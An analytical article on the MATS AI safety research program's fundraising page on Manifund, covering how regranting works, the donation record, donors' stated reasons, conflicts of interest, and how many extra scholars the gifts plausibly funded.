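# MATS fundraising on Manifund: the regrantors, the amounts and their reasons

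## What MATS asked for, and how giving on Manifund works

The MATS program pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced researchers, who mentor them through a project over a few months. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work at MATS is on alignment, the problem of getting such systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. MATS first stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security.

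In October 2023 MATS opened a fundraising page on Manifund, a US charity with a website where people post projects and ask for money. MATS set a goal of $1,000,000 and had raised $290,323 by November 2026. Foundations have given MATS far more, but Manifund publishes who gave what, and often why, so these gifts are much easier to follow than most.

### The program

MATS calls its participants scholars and gives each one a mentor, a stipend, housing, office space, seminars and coaching from its staff. According to MATS's Manifund listing, the staff also advertise the places, help with selection, run the logistics and give scholars a second source of advice, so a busy researcher can take on juniors without building an internship scheme. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith co-founded MATS and still run it, as chief executive and chief operating officer according to MATS's staff page. The listing gives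 MATS's size as eight full-time staff, with 60 scholars and 15 mentors in the latest cohort (one run of the program).

Those cohort figures match the Summer 2023 program, which MATS described in a long retrospective. Of 461 applicants, 69 entered a training phase in June, and 60 went on to about eight weeks of research. Of those 60, 50 took part in person, mostly in an office in Berkeley, California. Afterwards, 25 continued into an extension of about four months, most of them in London.

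The retrospective also helps explain why MATS wanted more donors. Money limited the number of scholars that summer, so MATS's executives rationed places among the mentors. They might give an experienced mentor four scholars before giving a newcomer one, but prefer the newcomer's first scholar to the experienced mentor's eighth. Elsewhere in the retrospective, MATS calls mentor time its main bottleneck. Money and mentor time could both limit places, because each mentor stated a maximum number of scholars. An extra donation could pay for another place only where a mentor was still below that maximum and a good enough applicant was waiting.

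### How a grant moves through Manifund

Manifund's legal name is Manifold for Charity. Its co-founder Austin Chen also co-founded the prediction-market company Manifold, and the charity began as a way for Manifold's users to give to good causes.

A grant usually starts with a public proposal. The applicant describes the project and, following Manifund's instructions, sets a minimum amount and a deadline. If offers reach the minimum in time, the project can go ahead. Members of the public offer their own money, while regrantors offer other people's money from a budget that Manifund lets them spend at their discretion. A regrantor can also approach someone directly and write the proposal for them, which ordinary donors cannot do. When Manifund launched its regranting program in 2023, it expected most such grants to begin with a conversation and take less than two weeks from there.

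The applicant then signs a contract. Clause 1.5 of Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, in a 2026 copy, reads: "The Charity has not yet decided to give this grant." Up to that point, a donor or regrantor has only recommended it. The wording reflects how charitable giving works in the US, where a donor gets a tax deduction for giving to the charity and the charity must keep control of the money. The contract also bars recipients from spending the grant on political campaigns, requires them to return any unspent funds, and lets Manifund ask for a progress report every six months.

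Manifund staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission, according to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*. Manifund reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason but says it will defer strongly to regrantors' judgement. The review is therefore mainly a legal check, and Manifund mostly lets the people offering the money decide whether a project deserves it.

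Once Manifund approves the grant, the money appears in the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it to a bank. MATS's money went through the account of Kidd, who posted the listing. Nine early donations to the project add up to $190,178, and the account then shows a single withdrawal of that amount.

Kidd's Manifund profile shows only one project, "MATS Program", and every project donation paid into the account carries that label. Any other appeal Kidd may have posted there for MATS therefore raised no money.

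### Where the regrantors' money came from

In regranting, one person makes the funding decisions that a foundation would normally give to a committee. The FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried this on a large scale in 2022. After FTX collapsed, applicants in the same circles waited a long time for answers, and Manifund thought individuals with budgets could answer faster.

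The money in 2023 came from two pools. In May an anonymous donor, whom Manifund calls "D" in its review of the year, offered about $1.5 million and picked five regrantors with strong credentials to spend it. Each could direct up to about $400,000. Manifund thought five people were too few for a lively discussion or a wide range of grants, so it added eleven more with about $50,000 each. It used this second pool to take a chance on people with little or no record of grantmaking. The money for it came from Manifund's own budget, mainly from a general support grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work.

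| | Large regrantors | Small regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 11 |
| Budget each | up to about $400,000 | about $50,000 |
| Total pool | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
| Source | anonymous donor "D" | Manifund's own budget |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |

In both columns the individual budgets add up to more than the pool. Manifund set the small regrantors' budgets expecting some of them to drop out or stay inactive. It misjudged the timing of the large regrantors, who were busy. Much of D's money looked likely to go unspent until several of them sent in recommendations in the last weeks of the year. Together they offered more than Manifund had, so it turned down two grants it would otherwise have approved.

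A commenter on the launch announcement had partly predicted this, warning that regrantors might not spend much of their money. The commenter, who had worked with the Long-Term Future Fund, preferred that fund's practice of averaging several people's votes. Chen conceded that voting made sense for grants above some size, perhaps $100,000, but thought speed mattered more for small ones. By that standard, a large regrantor's whole budget was big enough to justify a vote, but Manifund let one person decide how to spend it.

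Kidd became one of the small regrantors later in 2023, after Manifund opened applications. The head of an organisation raising money on the site was now also giving money out there. Manifund keeps the two roles separate in its accounts, since a regrantor cannot withdraw a regranting budget. Regrantors may give to their own projects, but Manifund scrutinises those grants more closely, and a March 2025 version of its rules generally forbids regrantors to pay their own salaries. Kidd's long list of outgoing grants includes none to MATS.

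The sums have grown since. When Manifund announced its 2025 regrantors, it had raised $2.25 million for them, with at least $100,000 for each (Manifund, 2025). In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund asked employees of AI companies who had become wealthy to pay for part of their own regranting budgets.

### What MATS put in the listing

MATS asked for general support, which it could spend on almost anything the program needed, including future cohorts, scholars' stipends and housing, office rent, food, computing, events, travel, contractors and payroll. The grant agreement ties a recipient to the project as described, so a researcher who raises money for one experiment has to run that experiment. Because MATS described its project so broadly, it could move a donation from rent to stipends without asking anyone. At the listing's figure of about $35,000 per scholar, the full $1,000,000 would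 have covered about 28 places.

MATS also told donors that it generally sought money from several sources, including Open Philanthropy (a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It said a recent Open Philanthropy grant covered twelve months of running costs but not another cohort. This was probably the most useful information on the page for a donor, since it meant that MATS would survive without the donation but that the number of scholars it could take was still undecided.

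MATS has edited the listing since 2023, and it now uses the program's later name, so the first donors read a somewhat different text. The current version describes four ways the program could go wrong. Readers can check some of MATS's answers to these risks against the retrospective on Summer 2023.

MATS might choose the wrong scholars and waste mentors' time and donors' money. To reduce this risk, it picks mentors with a strong record or good endorsements and lets them choose scholars using hard questions written for each mentor's research. Mentors were selective. One accepted nobody, and the highest acceptance rate was 31%. MATS still concluded later that some of the scholars accepted were unlikely to do work valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that a better application process could have identified them. For the next cohort, it hired an outside firm to test some applicants'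 programming skills.

MATS limits how many scholars a less experienced or less engaged mentor may take, with an exception for applicants who seem able to direct themselves. It also offers staff coaching and workshops to make up for weaker mentoring. Scholars rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average in Summer 2023, so weak mentoring was not the usual experience. It is less clear how much the coaching helps when mentoring is weak. MATS asked scholars who had used the coaching how large a grant they would have accepted instead. The mean answer was $3,705 and the median was $750, which suggests that a few people found it extremely useful and most found it mildly useful.

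The third worry is that MATS trains more researchers than the field can employ. MATS replies that its alumni have started organisations that hire, among them Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and that it expects new employers and funders to appear. It also says it offers the extension because two months is sometimes too short to tell which researchers are truly promising. It counts alumni who return to universities or industry as successes if they do more alignment-relevant work or gain skills that help them get alignment jobs later, a standard few careers would fail. The listing names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the employers of alumni but does not give the share of alumni who found such work, and MATS said in the retrospective that it was too early to judge the careers of its latest scholars.

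Finally, scholars might absorb their mentors' assumptions without examining them, which over time would make the whole field less critical. MATS tells scholars to "download but don't defer". It mixes people from different research groups in housing and discussions, invites speakers who disagree with one another, and lets scholars change mentors. It also requires each scholar to write a research plan a month into the in-person phase, stating which danger from AI the project addresses and how the work would reduce it. The plan is the most concrete of these safeguards, but it worked only moderately well in Summer 2023. Plans averaged 74 out of 100, and scholars tended to lose the most points on those two parts. Some mentors had told their scholars to prioritize their research over the plan.

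### Manifund and BERI as fiscal sponsors

A new organisation often lacks charitable status, so its donors cannot claim a tax deduction for their gifts. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that solves this by receiving gifts for the organisation and passing them on. It also oversees how the organisation spends the money and may handle bookkeeping, payroll and tax filings, as Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) explains.

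Until 2024, MATS's fiscal sponsor was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), so large grants for MATS were listed under other organisations' names. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $2,641,368 to BERI for the program. It directed another $732,631, for the Winter 2023-24 cohort, to AI Safety Support, which Open Philanthropy described as collaborating with BERI on the program.

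Manifund's role was not obvious even to people who wanted to give. In the comments under the listing, Craig Falls asked whether MATS was a 501(c)(3), the US tax code's category for charities, and whether a donor-advised fund could pay it. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor puts money in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. These funds can easily pay registered charities but have difficulty paying anyone else. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that a recipient without charitable status therefore needs a fiscal sponsor first.

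Chen was not sure of MATS's status but said that Manifund was a 501(c)(3) and could take the payment and forward it, with a $5,000 minimum because of the work involved. Falls had meanwhile found that the fund could pay BERI with a note mentioning MATS. Falls observed that going through Manifund would mean waiting for one payment to clear and then sending the money again, which made Manifund look rather like a donor-advised fund itself. Chen agreed, and said that Manifund also provided fiscal sponsorship for organisations like MATS. On this account, Manifund only accepted gifts for MATS, checked them and passed them along.

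MATS has since become a charity in its own right. The receipts it has published since then on its *Financial Transparency* page include $8,365, $10,000 and $400 from Manifund, which match three withdrawals from Kidd's account. Two larger, earlier withdrawals of $190,178 and $81,040 are not listed. They probably went to one of the organisations then holding MATS's money, though neither record names the bank account. MATS now takes gifts directly, including from donor-advised funds, so a US donor no longer needs BERI or Manifund to get the tax deduction.

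## Who gave, how much, and why

MATS has raised $290,323 on Manifund from 43 gifts. Two of them, for $150,000 and $80,000, made up 79% of the total. The median gift was $140, and the 27 gifts of $200 or less added up to $2,338, under 1% of the total.

### The donation record

These amounts come from the transaction list on Kidd's profile. Each of Kidd's six withdrawals exactly equals the total of the gifts that had arrived since the previous one, so the gifts fall into six batches. Manifund shows how long ago a transaction happened ("almost 3 years ago") instead of its date, so the table gives date ranges, based on a comparison of the list in April 2025 and November 2026.

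| Gifts | Number | When they arrived | Amount withdrawn | MATS's receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000, $17,533, $14,000, $6,000, $1,211, $500, $500, $300, $134 | 9 | November 2023 to early January 2024 | $190,178 | none listed |
| $80,000, $1,040 | 2 | mid-April to mid-May 2024 | $81,040 | none listed |
| Gifts of $10 to $2,000 | 26 | spring to November 2024 | $8,365 | November 29, 2024 |
| $10,000 | 1 | December 2024 or January 2025 | $10,000 | January 21, 2025 |
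| $200, $200 | 2 | January to March 2025 | $400 | May 2, 2025 |
| $10, $200, $130 | 3 | mid-2025 to March 2026 | $340 | none listed |
| **Total** | **43** | | **$290,323** | |

Three of the six withdrawals have no matching entry in MATS's list of receipts. The $340 withdrawal has no match because Kidd made it in spring 2026, and MATS lists no cash donations for that year. The $190,178 left Manifund in January or early February 2024, as MATS was separating from BERI, its fiscal sponsor.

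The $81,040 is harder to explain. Kidd withdrew it in April or May 2024, when MATS was already recording gifts in its own name. But BERI was still passing money on to MATS, and sent it $500,000 on May 10 and another $500,000 on June 3. If Manifund paid the $81,040 to BERI, it could have reached MATS as part of one of those transfers and been listed under BERI's name. This is a guess, but it would explain the gap without any money having gone missing.

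The total also leaves out anyone who gave through BERI, the route that Craig Falls had found.

### Matching donors to amounts

Kidd's transaction list shows amounts but not donors' names. Donors' own profiles list the gifts they have made, so those are usually the way to match a name to an amount. The profiles, one comment and one of Manifund's own accounts identify the source of five gifts, totaling $2,611.

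One of the five came from a survey. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, had surveyed people in alignment and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Philip Gubbins reported under the MATS listing that 26 respondents had chosen to donate $40 to MATS. At $40 each, that comes to $1,040, the exact amount of the gift that arrived alongside the $80,000. The $40 was presumably a reward for filling in the survey, which respondents could send to a charity. Gubbins did not give their reasons for choosing MATS.

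The other four are $1,501 from a Manifund matching fund, $50 from the researcher Neel Nanda, $10 from the video maker Michaël Rubens Trazzi, and $10 from a donor whose name on Manifund is a pretzel emoji. The last donor put $100 into an account in mid-2025, split it equally among ten projects, and posted nearly the same comment on twelve project pages, recommending a fictional film or television series about the risks of AI. The comment is unrelated to MATS but appears near the top of its page.

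That leaves $287,712, or 99% of the money, without an established donor. It includes both of the large gifts.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who was a Manifund regrantor in 2023, gave some of the money. When Manifund (2025) introduced its next group of regrantors, it mentioned "Evan Hubinger's grant to MATS itself" as an example of a grant it found less exciting than some others, but did not give the amount. Manifund's policy is to publish the size of every regrant and the regrantor's reasons, but neither Kidd's transaction list nor MATS's receipts link a sum to Hubinger.

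Tristan Hume probably gave too, but the evidence is weaker. He works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, at Anthropic, and Manifund counts him among its 2023 regrantors. He left a warm comment under the listing some time before mid-2024, and many people on Manifund comment when they give. The comment does not mention money, so it does not confirm that he gave or show how much.

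It is unclear from the record whether the two regrantors known to have favoured MATS made the two large gifts. Manifund labels both regrants and personal gifts "project donation", so either large gift could have come from a private donor who never commented. Hubinger could equally have given the $17,533 or the $14,000, or have given more than once. The $150,000 gift was three times what a small regrantor had to spend in 2023, so if it was a regrant, it probably came from one of the five large budgets.

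Nanda and Adam Gleave, two of the regrantors, did not make the large gifts, according to their transaction lists. Nanda gave MATS only the $50. Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI, had $400,000 to regrant from 2023. He spent $35,530 of it on two other projects, and the remaining $364,470 went back to Manifund.

The anonymous donor "D" funded the large regranting budgets, so even a complete list of regrantors would not show whose money MATS received. Hubinger, for example, chose to give to MATS, but the person who paid for his grant may still be unknown.

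Regrantors seem to have lost interest in the program's page since then. Manifund's index of regrants, *Where regrantors give*, lists 146 between spring 2025 and summer 2026, none of them to the MATS page. The page raised $340 over roughly the same period.

### Hume's and Hubinger's reasons

In late 2023, while the first nine gifts were arriving, Kidd posted that MATS did not appear to be short of money for its winter cohort and would put further donations towards the following summer. Kidd then posted a correction, saying that several more mentors had come forward and money was limiting the winter cohort again.

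Hume wrote that he had visited the program and was impressed by the people he met there. He thought many impressive people had got in and made connections through it, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who did interpretability research at MATS and went on to co-found Apollo Research. According to Hume, Hobbhahn's work at MATS helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. Hume did not discuss the budget in his comment.

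This is better evidence than most praise of a training program, because Hume worked on interpretability at Anthropic and was in a position to know what had influenced the work there. He had also acted on his opinion of Hobbhahn by helping to fund Apollo. Between August and December 2023, Hume, Hubinger and a third regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave Apollo $335,000, according to Manifund. Hobbhahn has since become a Manifund regrantor.

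Still, Hobbhahn is one scholar, and Hume picked him because his case had turned out well. A donor using his case to judge a gift to MATS would want to know how many scholars did comparably useful work, and whether Hobbhahn would have founded something like Apollo anyway. Hume addressed neither question. His comment is good evidence that MATS attracted strong people, but much weaker evidence that the program made them so.

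Hubinger's reason for giving to MATS is not in Manifund's post. The closest thing is a note he wrote on Manifund about a different grant, to a researcher working alone. He supported that grant because the researcher had a solid record and someone he trusted had recommended it. But he was usually sceptical of such projects, and wrote that independent alignment work without mentorship "doesn't have a fantastic track record". That view would be an obvious reason to like MATS, which mainly provides mentorship, but Hubinger did not make the connection in that note, so it should not be taken as his actual reason.

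He added that he would have paid for the whole project, but his regranting budget was starting to run out. Giving to MATS left him less for independent researchers and new organisations, and by the end he had to choose between them.

### EA Community Choice and the token gifts

Nanda and Trazzi gave during EA Community Choice, a funding round that Manifund ran in August and September 2024. Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024) explains the rules. An anonymous donor put up $200,000. Half went to members of the effective altruism community to give to projects in the round. Each member could claim $100, plus another $100 for each of several kinds of involvement, such as organising a local group or working full-time at an effective altruism organisation, up to a total of $800. The other half was matching money, which Manifund divided among the projects by quadratic funding.

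Under quadratic funding, the match depends much more on how many people give than on how much they give. In the standard version, the organiser adds up the square roots of the individual gifts, squares the total and subtracts what the donors gave. If ten people give $10 each, the square roots add up to about 31.6. The square of that sum is 1,000, and subtracting the $100 they gave leaves a match of $900. If one person gives the same $100, the square root is 10, its square is 100, and the match is zero. If the matches for all the projects exceed the money available, the organiser scales them down in proportion.

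Manifund wanted to give ordinary members of the community a say in decisions that a few large funders normally make, because it thought those funders miss things people know locally. It suggested that participants reward projects for value they had already received, and worry less about what more money would do. This explains why the comments from the round express thanks more than they evaluate grants.

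Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and is a MATS mentor. He wrote that mentoring had been very valuable to him, that his scholars had done excellent work, and that several had gone on to very high-impact roles. His main argument was that MATS had let him mentor many more people than he could have managed alone, which he believed had significantly magnified both his impact and theirs. Although this is one mentor's estimate of his own productivity, it is a stronger argument for the program than Hume's, because it is about something MATS does that a good scholar and a willing mentor could not easily do for themselves.

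After making this case, Nanda gave MATS $50. He explained that he did not think the round was well placed to support a funding opportunity as large as MATS, but that a token donation seemed in the spirit of the thing. His transactions show a $600 deposit, apparently his allowance for the round, followed by gifts of $50 or $100 to nine projects. The small sum is therefore very little evidence of how good he thought MATS was. At about $35,000 per scholar, his entire allowance would have paid for less than 2% of a place.

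Trazzi gave $10 for much the same reason. He makes videos about AI risk and has no regrantor label on his profile, so he gave as an ordinary community member. He wrote that many people he regularly dealt with had been through MATS and got a lot out of it, and that he wanted to show appreciation and cast a vote in the quadratic funding.

Trazzi's $10 was worth more than $10 to MATS because it also counted as a vote for how to divide the matching fund. During the weeks of the round, MATS received nineteen gifts of $200 or less, totaling $1,274, and one of $2,000. The matching fund added $1,501. If Manifund used the standard formula and each gift came from a different person, the match would have been between $55 and $70 smaller without Trazzi's $10, depending on whether the $2,000 counted. That money would have gone to other projects, because the pool was fixed.

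Manifund's matching account paid 54 projects. MATS received $1,501, the thirteenth-largest payment, while Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, received $24,628. Nanda seems to have been right that the round suited smaller projects, because the match covered about 4% of the cost of one MATS scholar, while the same sum could make a noticeable difference to a video series or a local group.

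The donor's anonymity bothered some people. Under the announcement, one commenter argued that a project accepting this money was trusting Manifund to have vetted its source, and that organisations in the movement should be more careful after the collapse of FTX. Another replied that few charities investigate who is behind a $5,000 cheque. The second view is surely more practical for a sum like $1,501, but the objection has more force for the big regranting budgets, where a recipient could get a hundred times as much from a donor whose name it did not know.

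### Donors with a stake in MATS

Everyone known to have explained their support for MATS had some connection to it. Hubinger and Nanda mentored its scholars, Hume's team had used a scholar's research, and Trazzi knew many alumni. The mentors have the most direct interest, because a mentor who gives to MATS may be helping to pay for their own assistants. MATS tells prospective mentors that scholars are often good research assistants and future hires, and it limits how many scholars each mentor may take when money is short.

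The same connections gave these people their useful knowledge. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, treats such private knowledge as the main attraction of regranting. Richardson, who works for Manifund, gives the example of Jesse Hoogland, whom Hubinger had mentored at MATS and later helped to fund. Hubinger could judge Hoogland's promise in a way that a donor reading an application could not. The argument applies less well to MATS as a whole. Hubinger knew his own scholars well, but he would have known the other mentors' scholars much more as an outsider would, and he still had an interest in MATS growing.

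Manifund deals with such conflicts mostly by disclosure. The regrant form has a section for them, and Gleave's write-ups still include its prompt, which lists romantic, professional, financial, housemate and family relationships with the recipient. Manifund's account of Hubinger's grant to MATS doesn't include his answer, which would show whether he regarded mentoring as a conflict.

Kidd has the most complicated position, as both the head of MATS and a regrantor. Kidd has made no grants to MATS, but has acknowledged that it can gain from Kidd's grants to other people. In early 2024 Kidd gave $15,000 to Catalyze Impact, which planned to help people start AI safety organisations. In the write-up, Kidd disclosed an unpaid advisory role there, noted that one of the team had been a MATS scholar, and expected many future participants to be MATS alumni. Kidd also wrote that funders might judge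 MATS by what its alumni achieve. A successful grant to an alumnus could therefore help MATS raise money later. Kidd had taken a more relaxed view a few months earlier, when giving $20,000 to Hoogland's project, writing that Hoogland had been a MATS scholar but that this was not a conflict of interest.

Trazzi gave MATS $10 in the same round in which Kidd gave $600 to one of Trazzi's video projects. Kidd's grants to Trazzi's work have since reached $11,600. The $10 is very unlikely to have secured those grants, but the overlap shows how small this circle of donors and recipients is, and how often the same people both give and receive money.

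Kidd was most careful with a proposal to assess the impact of AI safety organisations, a study that could easily have covered MATS. Kidd wanted more public work of this kind but paid for only part of it, partly to reduce the conflict of interest, and asked the researcher to publish the key results in a public database where others could look for discrepancies.

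## What the donations paid for

Kidd credits the Manifund donations with about 11 additional scholars. Most of them were in the Winter 2023-24 cohort, when MATS was short of money. The two or three credited to later gifts are much more doubtful.

### From 8.5 scholars to about 11

In spring 2024 Kidd reported on MATS's Manifund page that donations had supported 8.5 additional scholars that winter, at $22,400 each. The first nine gifts totaled $190,178, which is 8.5 times $22,400, so Kidd seems to have calculated the number of scholars from the money raised rather than counting individual people.

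In the same update, Kidd asked for money for Summer 2024, when one more scholar would cost $24,400. MATS had 1,220 applicants and expected to accept 3-5% of them, or 37 to 61 people. It had accepted 15% of 429 applicants for the winter, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues in MATS's retrospective on that cohort.

Another $81,040 arrived in April or May. Around the same time, Kidd posted that the Summer 2024 program needed no more money and that new donations would go towards the following winter's program. Around September, Kidd thanked Manifund's donors for supporting about 11 additional scholars so far.

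Kidd did not show how 8.5 scholars became 11. At $24,400 each, $81,040 pays for 3.3 more, for a total of 11.8, which rounds to 12. At the listing's $35,000 each, it pays for 2.3 more, for a total of 10.8, which rounds to 11. But Kidd may instead have divided the whole $271,218 raised by then by $24,400, which gives 11.1. The cost of a place in Summer 2024 therefore can't be worked out from the total of 11. The $19,105 received since would pay for about half a place at $35,000.

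### Why the cost per scholar varies

The $22,400 was the actual cost of an extra winter place, while the $24,400 was a forecast for the summer. Both are marginal costs, meaning the cost of adding one more scholar to a cohort that is already going ahead. They include the scholar's housing, meals and desk, but not fixed costs such as the chief executive's salary.

The average cost per scholar would be higher, because it would include a share of staff and other fixed costs. Open Philanthropy's November 2023 grants for MATS came to $3,373,999. If MATS had spent all of that on the winter's 63 scholars, the average would have been about $53,600 each. Some of the money probably paid for staff after the winter, so the true average is uncertain.

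The stipend most likely explains why the listing's $35,000 is higher than $22,400. Staff time does not, because MATS says the $35,000 excludes it. Stipends that winter came from a separate organisation, AI Safety Support, which paid scholars $30 an hour, according to Rocket and colleagues. Ten weeks at 40 hours a week comes to $12,000, and adding that to $22,400 gives $34,400. The previous summer's rate was $40 an hour for eight weeks, or $12,800, and subtracting that from $35,000 leaves $22,200. MATS has not itemised either figure, but these results are close enough to $35,000 and $22,400 to suggest that $22,400 excludes the stipend.

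If so, each place credited to Manifund's donors also needed about $12,000 from AI Safety Support. The donors would have paid roughly two thirds of the cost of 8.5 places, equivalent to the full cost of 5.5.

The dollar figures also leave out the mentors' time. When MATS asked mentors about taking on another scholar, 95% said it would have taken time from their own projects.

### Whether the scholars were extra

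There is good evidence that donations let MATS take more scholars in the winter cohort than it otherwise would have. MATS had told donors that its recent Open Philanthropy grant did not cover another cohort, and mentors wanted more scholars than MATS could afford. Fifteen people took part in Nanda's training phase without a stipend because there was no money to pay them, and MATS had enough programming tests for only 20-32% of each mentor's applicants. Rocket and colleagues write that MATS was unlikely to save significant money for a later program if it could pay for another scholar in the next one. A donation in late 2023 was therefore likely to be spent that winter.

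The retrospective makes a larger claim in its acknowledgements, where it thanks Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and Manifund's donors, "especially Manifund Regrantor Tristan Hume", and says that without their donations MATS could not have run the winter program or kept some essential staff. This confirms that Hume gave, but not how much. The claim is hard to reconcile with Kidd's arithmetic, because money that keeps a program open or pays its staff is not buying extra places at $22,400 each. It also covers all the donors together, so it does not show what MATS would have done if only the Manifund money had been missing.

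The main argument against the claim is that money is interchangeable. Suppose a large funder has decided that MATS should have 63 scholars and will pay whatever other donors don't. If the other donors give $190,000, the large funder gives $190,000 less, and the cohort stays the same size. In effect, the other donors have paid for whatever the large funder does with the money it saved.

Open Philanthropy could have played that role. It recommended its November 2023 grants the month after the Manifund page opened, with money from Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)* (2023) records $732,631 for the winter cohort, enough for 61 stipends of $12,000, or nearly the whole cohort. This suggests that Open Philanthropy may already have expected MATS to take about 60 people. But if the grant also had to cover the $4,800 paid to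 each of 24 people in Nanda's training phase, it could have funded only 51 full stipends, leaving a gap for other donors to fill.

Open Philanthropy's grants show no sign that it cut back in response to the Manifund gifts. For Summer 2023 it had recommended $428,942 through BERI, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023), and it lists another $1,240,840 through AI Safety Support. The November total was twice those two amounts combined. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) describes the larger part of that total only as support for the program and doesn't mention other donors. However, a cut of $190,178 would be less than 6% of the November total, too small to detect in these figures.

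The case for the later scholars is weaker. The $81,040 arrived around the time Kidd announced that the summer cohort had enough money. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $2,381,609 awarded in May for that summer and the following winter. Its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) added $3,382,029 in June. MATS wrote in the discussion under the retrospective that it was "not currently bottlenecked on funding" for its summer plans, and that a shortage of mentors was limiting its work on AI governance. The two or three summer scholars credited to Manifund might well have had places anyway, unless MATS kept the money for the winter.

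A budget from October 2023 would largely settle the matter. If MATS was then planning for 54 or 55 scholars and had spent everything by March, Kidd's 8.5 is about right. If Open Philanthropy had agreed to pay for 63 regardless of what anyone else gave, the number is close to zero. It would also help to know whether Open Philanthropy asked about MATS's other income before deciding how much to give.

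Even an extra place at MATS may not add a researcher to the field. When MATS asked the winter scholars what they would have done without the program, 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something else. So for over a third of the cohort, MATS mainly changed how well they did alignment research and how much support they had.

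The extra scholars were probably also less promising than the average one. MATS rationed places among its mentors, so a smaller budget would have cut the places it valued least. It also believes that most of its impact comes from a few exceptional people, who would probably have got in even with a smaller budget. However, the retrospective describes the applicants it narrowly rejected as generally quite talented. By late 2025, MATS was reporting that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked on AI safety, but the rate was probably lower for the last eight or nine people admitted.

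### Manifund's share of MATS's income

MATS's published receipts show how small a part Manifund has played since MATS became independent.

| Source | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $4,042,029 | 64.7% | $15,453,260 | 74.0% |
| Good Ventures | – | – | $4,558,450 | 21.8% |
| BERI | $1,500,000 | 24.0% | $450,000 | 2.2% |
| Founders Pledge | $584,000 | 9.3% | – | – |
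| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | – | $289,000 | 1.4% |
| Manifund | $8,365 | 0.1% | $10,400 | 0.05% |
| Others | $114,000 | 1.8% | $130,294 | 0.6% |
| **Total** | **$6,248,394** | | **$20,891,404** | |

The 2024 column omits Kidd's two large withdrawals from early that year. Including them brings the money from Manifund to $279,583, a little over 4% of the total. The column also omits Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS through AI Safety Support, which were $2,381,609 in May and, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026), $709,567 in October for the extension phase. Including these grants as well would lower Manifund's share to about 3%.

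There is much less doubt about 2025, when Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied 96% of the cash MATS received and Manifund supplied about 0.05%. Schwab Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds, passed on $50,000 that year, nearly five times as much as Manifund.

Kidd has used this kind of reasoning as a regrantor. In 2024 Kidd called a Center for AI Safety project a likely candidate for a grant, but gave priority to projects whose funding would "funge less with Open Phil", meaning it would replace less of the money Open Phil would otherwise have given. Kidd also gave PIBBSS, another AI safety research program, only the $25,000 minimum it had asked for, partly because its large budget and good record made the grant less likely to change anything. By that standard MATS was already a weak candidate for a small donor in mid-2024, and its income has grown considerably since.

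### Later appeals and growth

In late 2024, Kidd asked for donations towards Summer 2025 at $35,000 per additional scholar, and cited the 11 scholars credited to Manifund as proof that individual gifts had helped. Kidd reported on the Manifund page that 48 mentors had expressed interest in that summer. They might not all be selected, but the number suggested that MATS would have mentors for more scholars if it could fund those scholars.

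Kidd made a different case on November 21, 2025, in the discussion *What would your organisation do with extra funding?* Kidd acknowledged that Coefficient Giving was funding MATS well and asked for money to expand. MATS was then taking 100 fellows (previously called scholars) twice a year. It wanted to take 120 each time, add a third cohort in the autumn, and offer senior researchers a residency of one to two years. Each additional fellow would cost $40,800, so the 40 extra places in the summer and winter cohorts would cost about $1.6 million a year, more than five times what the Manifund page has raised in total.

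MATS has since carried out much of this plan. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The first autumn cohort followed, from September 28 to December 4, as MATS moved to three fellowships a year. By its own count, MATS had 527 alumni when it advertised the autumn places. The next cohort will run from January 19 to April 10, 2027, with a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical subjects. Very little of the money for this growth can have come through Manifund.

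The $40,800 figure may already be too low. For Summer 2027, MATS advertises a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, totaling $43,200 before housing, food or travel. The cash cost could be lower, because AI companies donate some of the computing. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI donated access to its products, worth an estimated $120,000.

Kidd's other argument for small donors is that MATS needs money from a variety of sources, which "lets us run larger programs with further research diversity". According to the retrospective, the size of a cohort depends on how much money MATS raises, which depends partly on how much funders like the mentors. If the largest funder is unenthusiastic about some line of research, a donor with different tastes could pay for the mentors and scholars who pursue it.

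A staff member at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, similarly wrote that more money and a broader mix of strategies among funders make the field "healthier and more resilient", and mentioned that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding some organisations. A program that relies on one funder could lose most of its income this way.

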